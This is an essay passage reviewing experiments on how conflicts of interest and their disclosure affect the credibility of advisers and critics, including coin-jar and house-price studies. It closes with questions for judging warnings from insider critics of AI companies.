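In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether people believe speakers who argue against their own interest. They attributed arguments about the powers of the courts to either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as a respected official when he argued for stronger ones. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* uses the study to illustrate how speakers earn trust by arguing against self-interest.

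*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a later experiment by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken that looked at why this happens. Participants read about a company that was polluting a river near a small western town. A candidate for mayor gave a speech calling for major changes to the company's waste disposal, even though these might put it in financial trouble. Some participants learned that he had worked with environmental groups, and others that he had worked with industry. The experimenters also varied his audience, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and business people who depended on tourism.

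The speech was less persuasive when participants could have predicted it from the speaker's past or his audience. When he had an environmental background, they thought him sincere but likely to see only one side, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. When he was addressing environmentalists, they thought he might be telling the crowd what it wanted to hear and judged him insincere, which the researchers called a reporting bias.

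Critics of technology companies can have either bias. A shareholder who softens her criticism to protect the share price has a reporting bias, which would fade after she sold. Someone who has spent years among people convinced that AI will end the world may have a knowledge bias, which giving up shares would not remove.

Wood notes that other experiments had sometimes failed to find this effect. In one from 1968, the audience found a speaker who took the expected side slightly less credible than a speaker they knew nothing about, but both speakers changed equally many minds. She also predicted that people who already strongly disagreed with an extreme message would dismiss it as biased, whoever gave it. The experiments were also short, and their subjects were students who had nothing at stake and no way to investigate.

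People also tend to think less of critics with mixed motives. In experiments that other researchers later repeated with 501 people, observers judged someone who did good partly for profit as less ethical than someone who acted purely for profit. This may help explain why a critic with a book deal attracts more scorn than a former colleague who kept his shares and said nothing. But that scorn is a reaction to the critic's character and isn't evidence of whether the warning is true.

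Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing an interest can backfire, even though listeners who know about it can allow for it. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. In the experiment, 147 students played either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away and guessed its value, earning more for accuracy. Advisers examined the jar closely and suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators were told of this conflict of interest in only some of the sessions.

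| Average per jar (true average $18.16) | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the conflict was public. They may have felt freer to mislead a listener who had been warned, or they may have expected a discount and inflated their figures to offset it. Estimators seemed to discount the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average guess in the last column is almost exactly right only by luck, because people tended to undervalue the jars and the bad advice pushed their guesses up. The individual guesses were scattered widely, and the errors were larger.

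The drop in earnings narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People had also undervalued the jars, so inflated advice was often closer to the truth by accident. To avoid this, Cain and his colleagues ran a second experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of real Pittsburgh houses, which people could judge more accurately. This time advisers had to write the disclosure by hand. For houses that had sold for about $190,000, they suggested an average of $236,137 when their conflict was hidden and $255,394 when it was disclosed. A later replication again found that disclosure made the advice more biased, but it found little or no sign that disclosure changed how much people discounted the advice. In the combined results of both house experiments, people who received the advice ended up with less money after disclosure.

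Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the estimators' side of the coin experiment online, using photographs of jars and advice taken from the original averages. He measured how far people's guesses were from what a well-informed, unbiased adviser would have said. Unbiased advice helped most, with guesses off by $3.56, compared with $4.85 for biased advice without disclosure, $6.49 for the more biased advice that came with disclosure, and $11.65 for no advice. Even the worst advice was much better than none, which is a good argument against ignoring conflicted insiders.

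Disclosure doesn't always make advice worse. Sah (2019) found in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* that it can reduce bias when people expect advisers to put clients first. *Nothing to Declare*, a set of three experiments with real money, found that it can help when advisers can avoid the conflict altogether. Insider critics can sometimes do this, as Barnes did by selling her OpenAI shares, but employees whose shares are locked up in a private company often can't.

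The advisers in the experiments could profit from a high guess and faced no penalty for misleading anyone, whereas a critic who warns the public may lose friends, work and money. The experiments still suggest that a critic who announces "I own shares, so judge for yourselves" gives listeners a fact they will find hard to use. Listeners also need to know which way the interest might bias the critic, how large it is, and what other sources they can check.

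### Questions to ask of any warning

- **What did the critic see?** Separate what she witnessed from what she heard, and both from what she predicts. Her job and dates of employment help here. Parker could describe Facebook's early intentions, but he had left before it introduced the Like button.
- **What can outsiders check?** Look for documents, dates, test results and named decisions. A forecast becomes checkable if it has a deadline. Goldman thought that track records might be a layperson's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be obvious to everyone later. He gave the example of an eclipse, which takes training to predict but which anyone in the street can see when it comes.
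- **What did she give up?** Compare the sum with what she had left and with what she could expect to earn from speaking. Find out whether she believed that she would lose the money, as Kokotajlo did, even if she later kept it.
- **What does she still hold?** Include shares, job offers, contracts that forbid criticism, and any business or campaign that would benefit. Then ask which of her claims would help those interests and which would hurt them. If the worry appears in messages from before the interest existed, the interest is a poor explanation for it.
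- **Who agrees independently?** Prefer people with different employers, different finances and their own evidence. An outside tester who tried to prove the critic wrong and failed is worth more than a hundred colleagues who shared her post.
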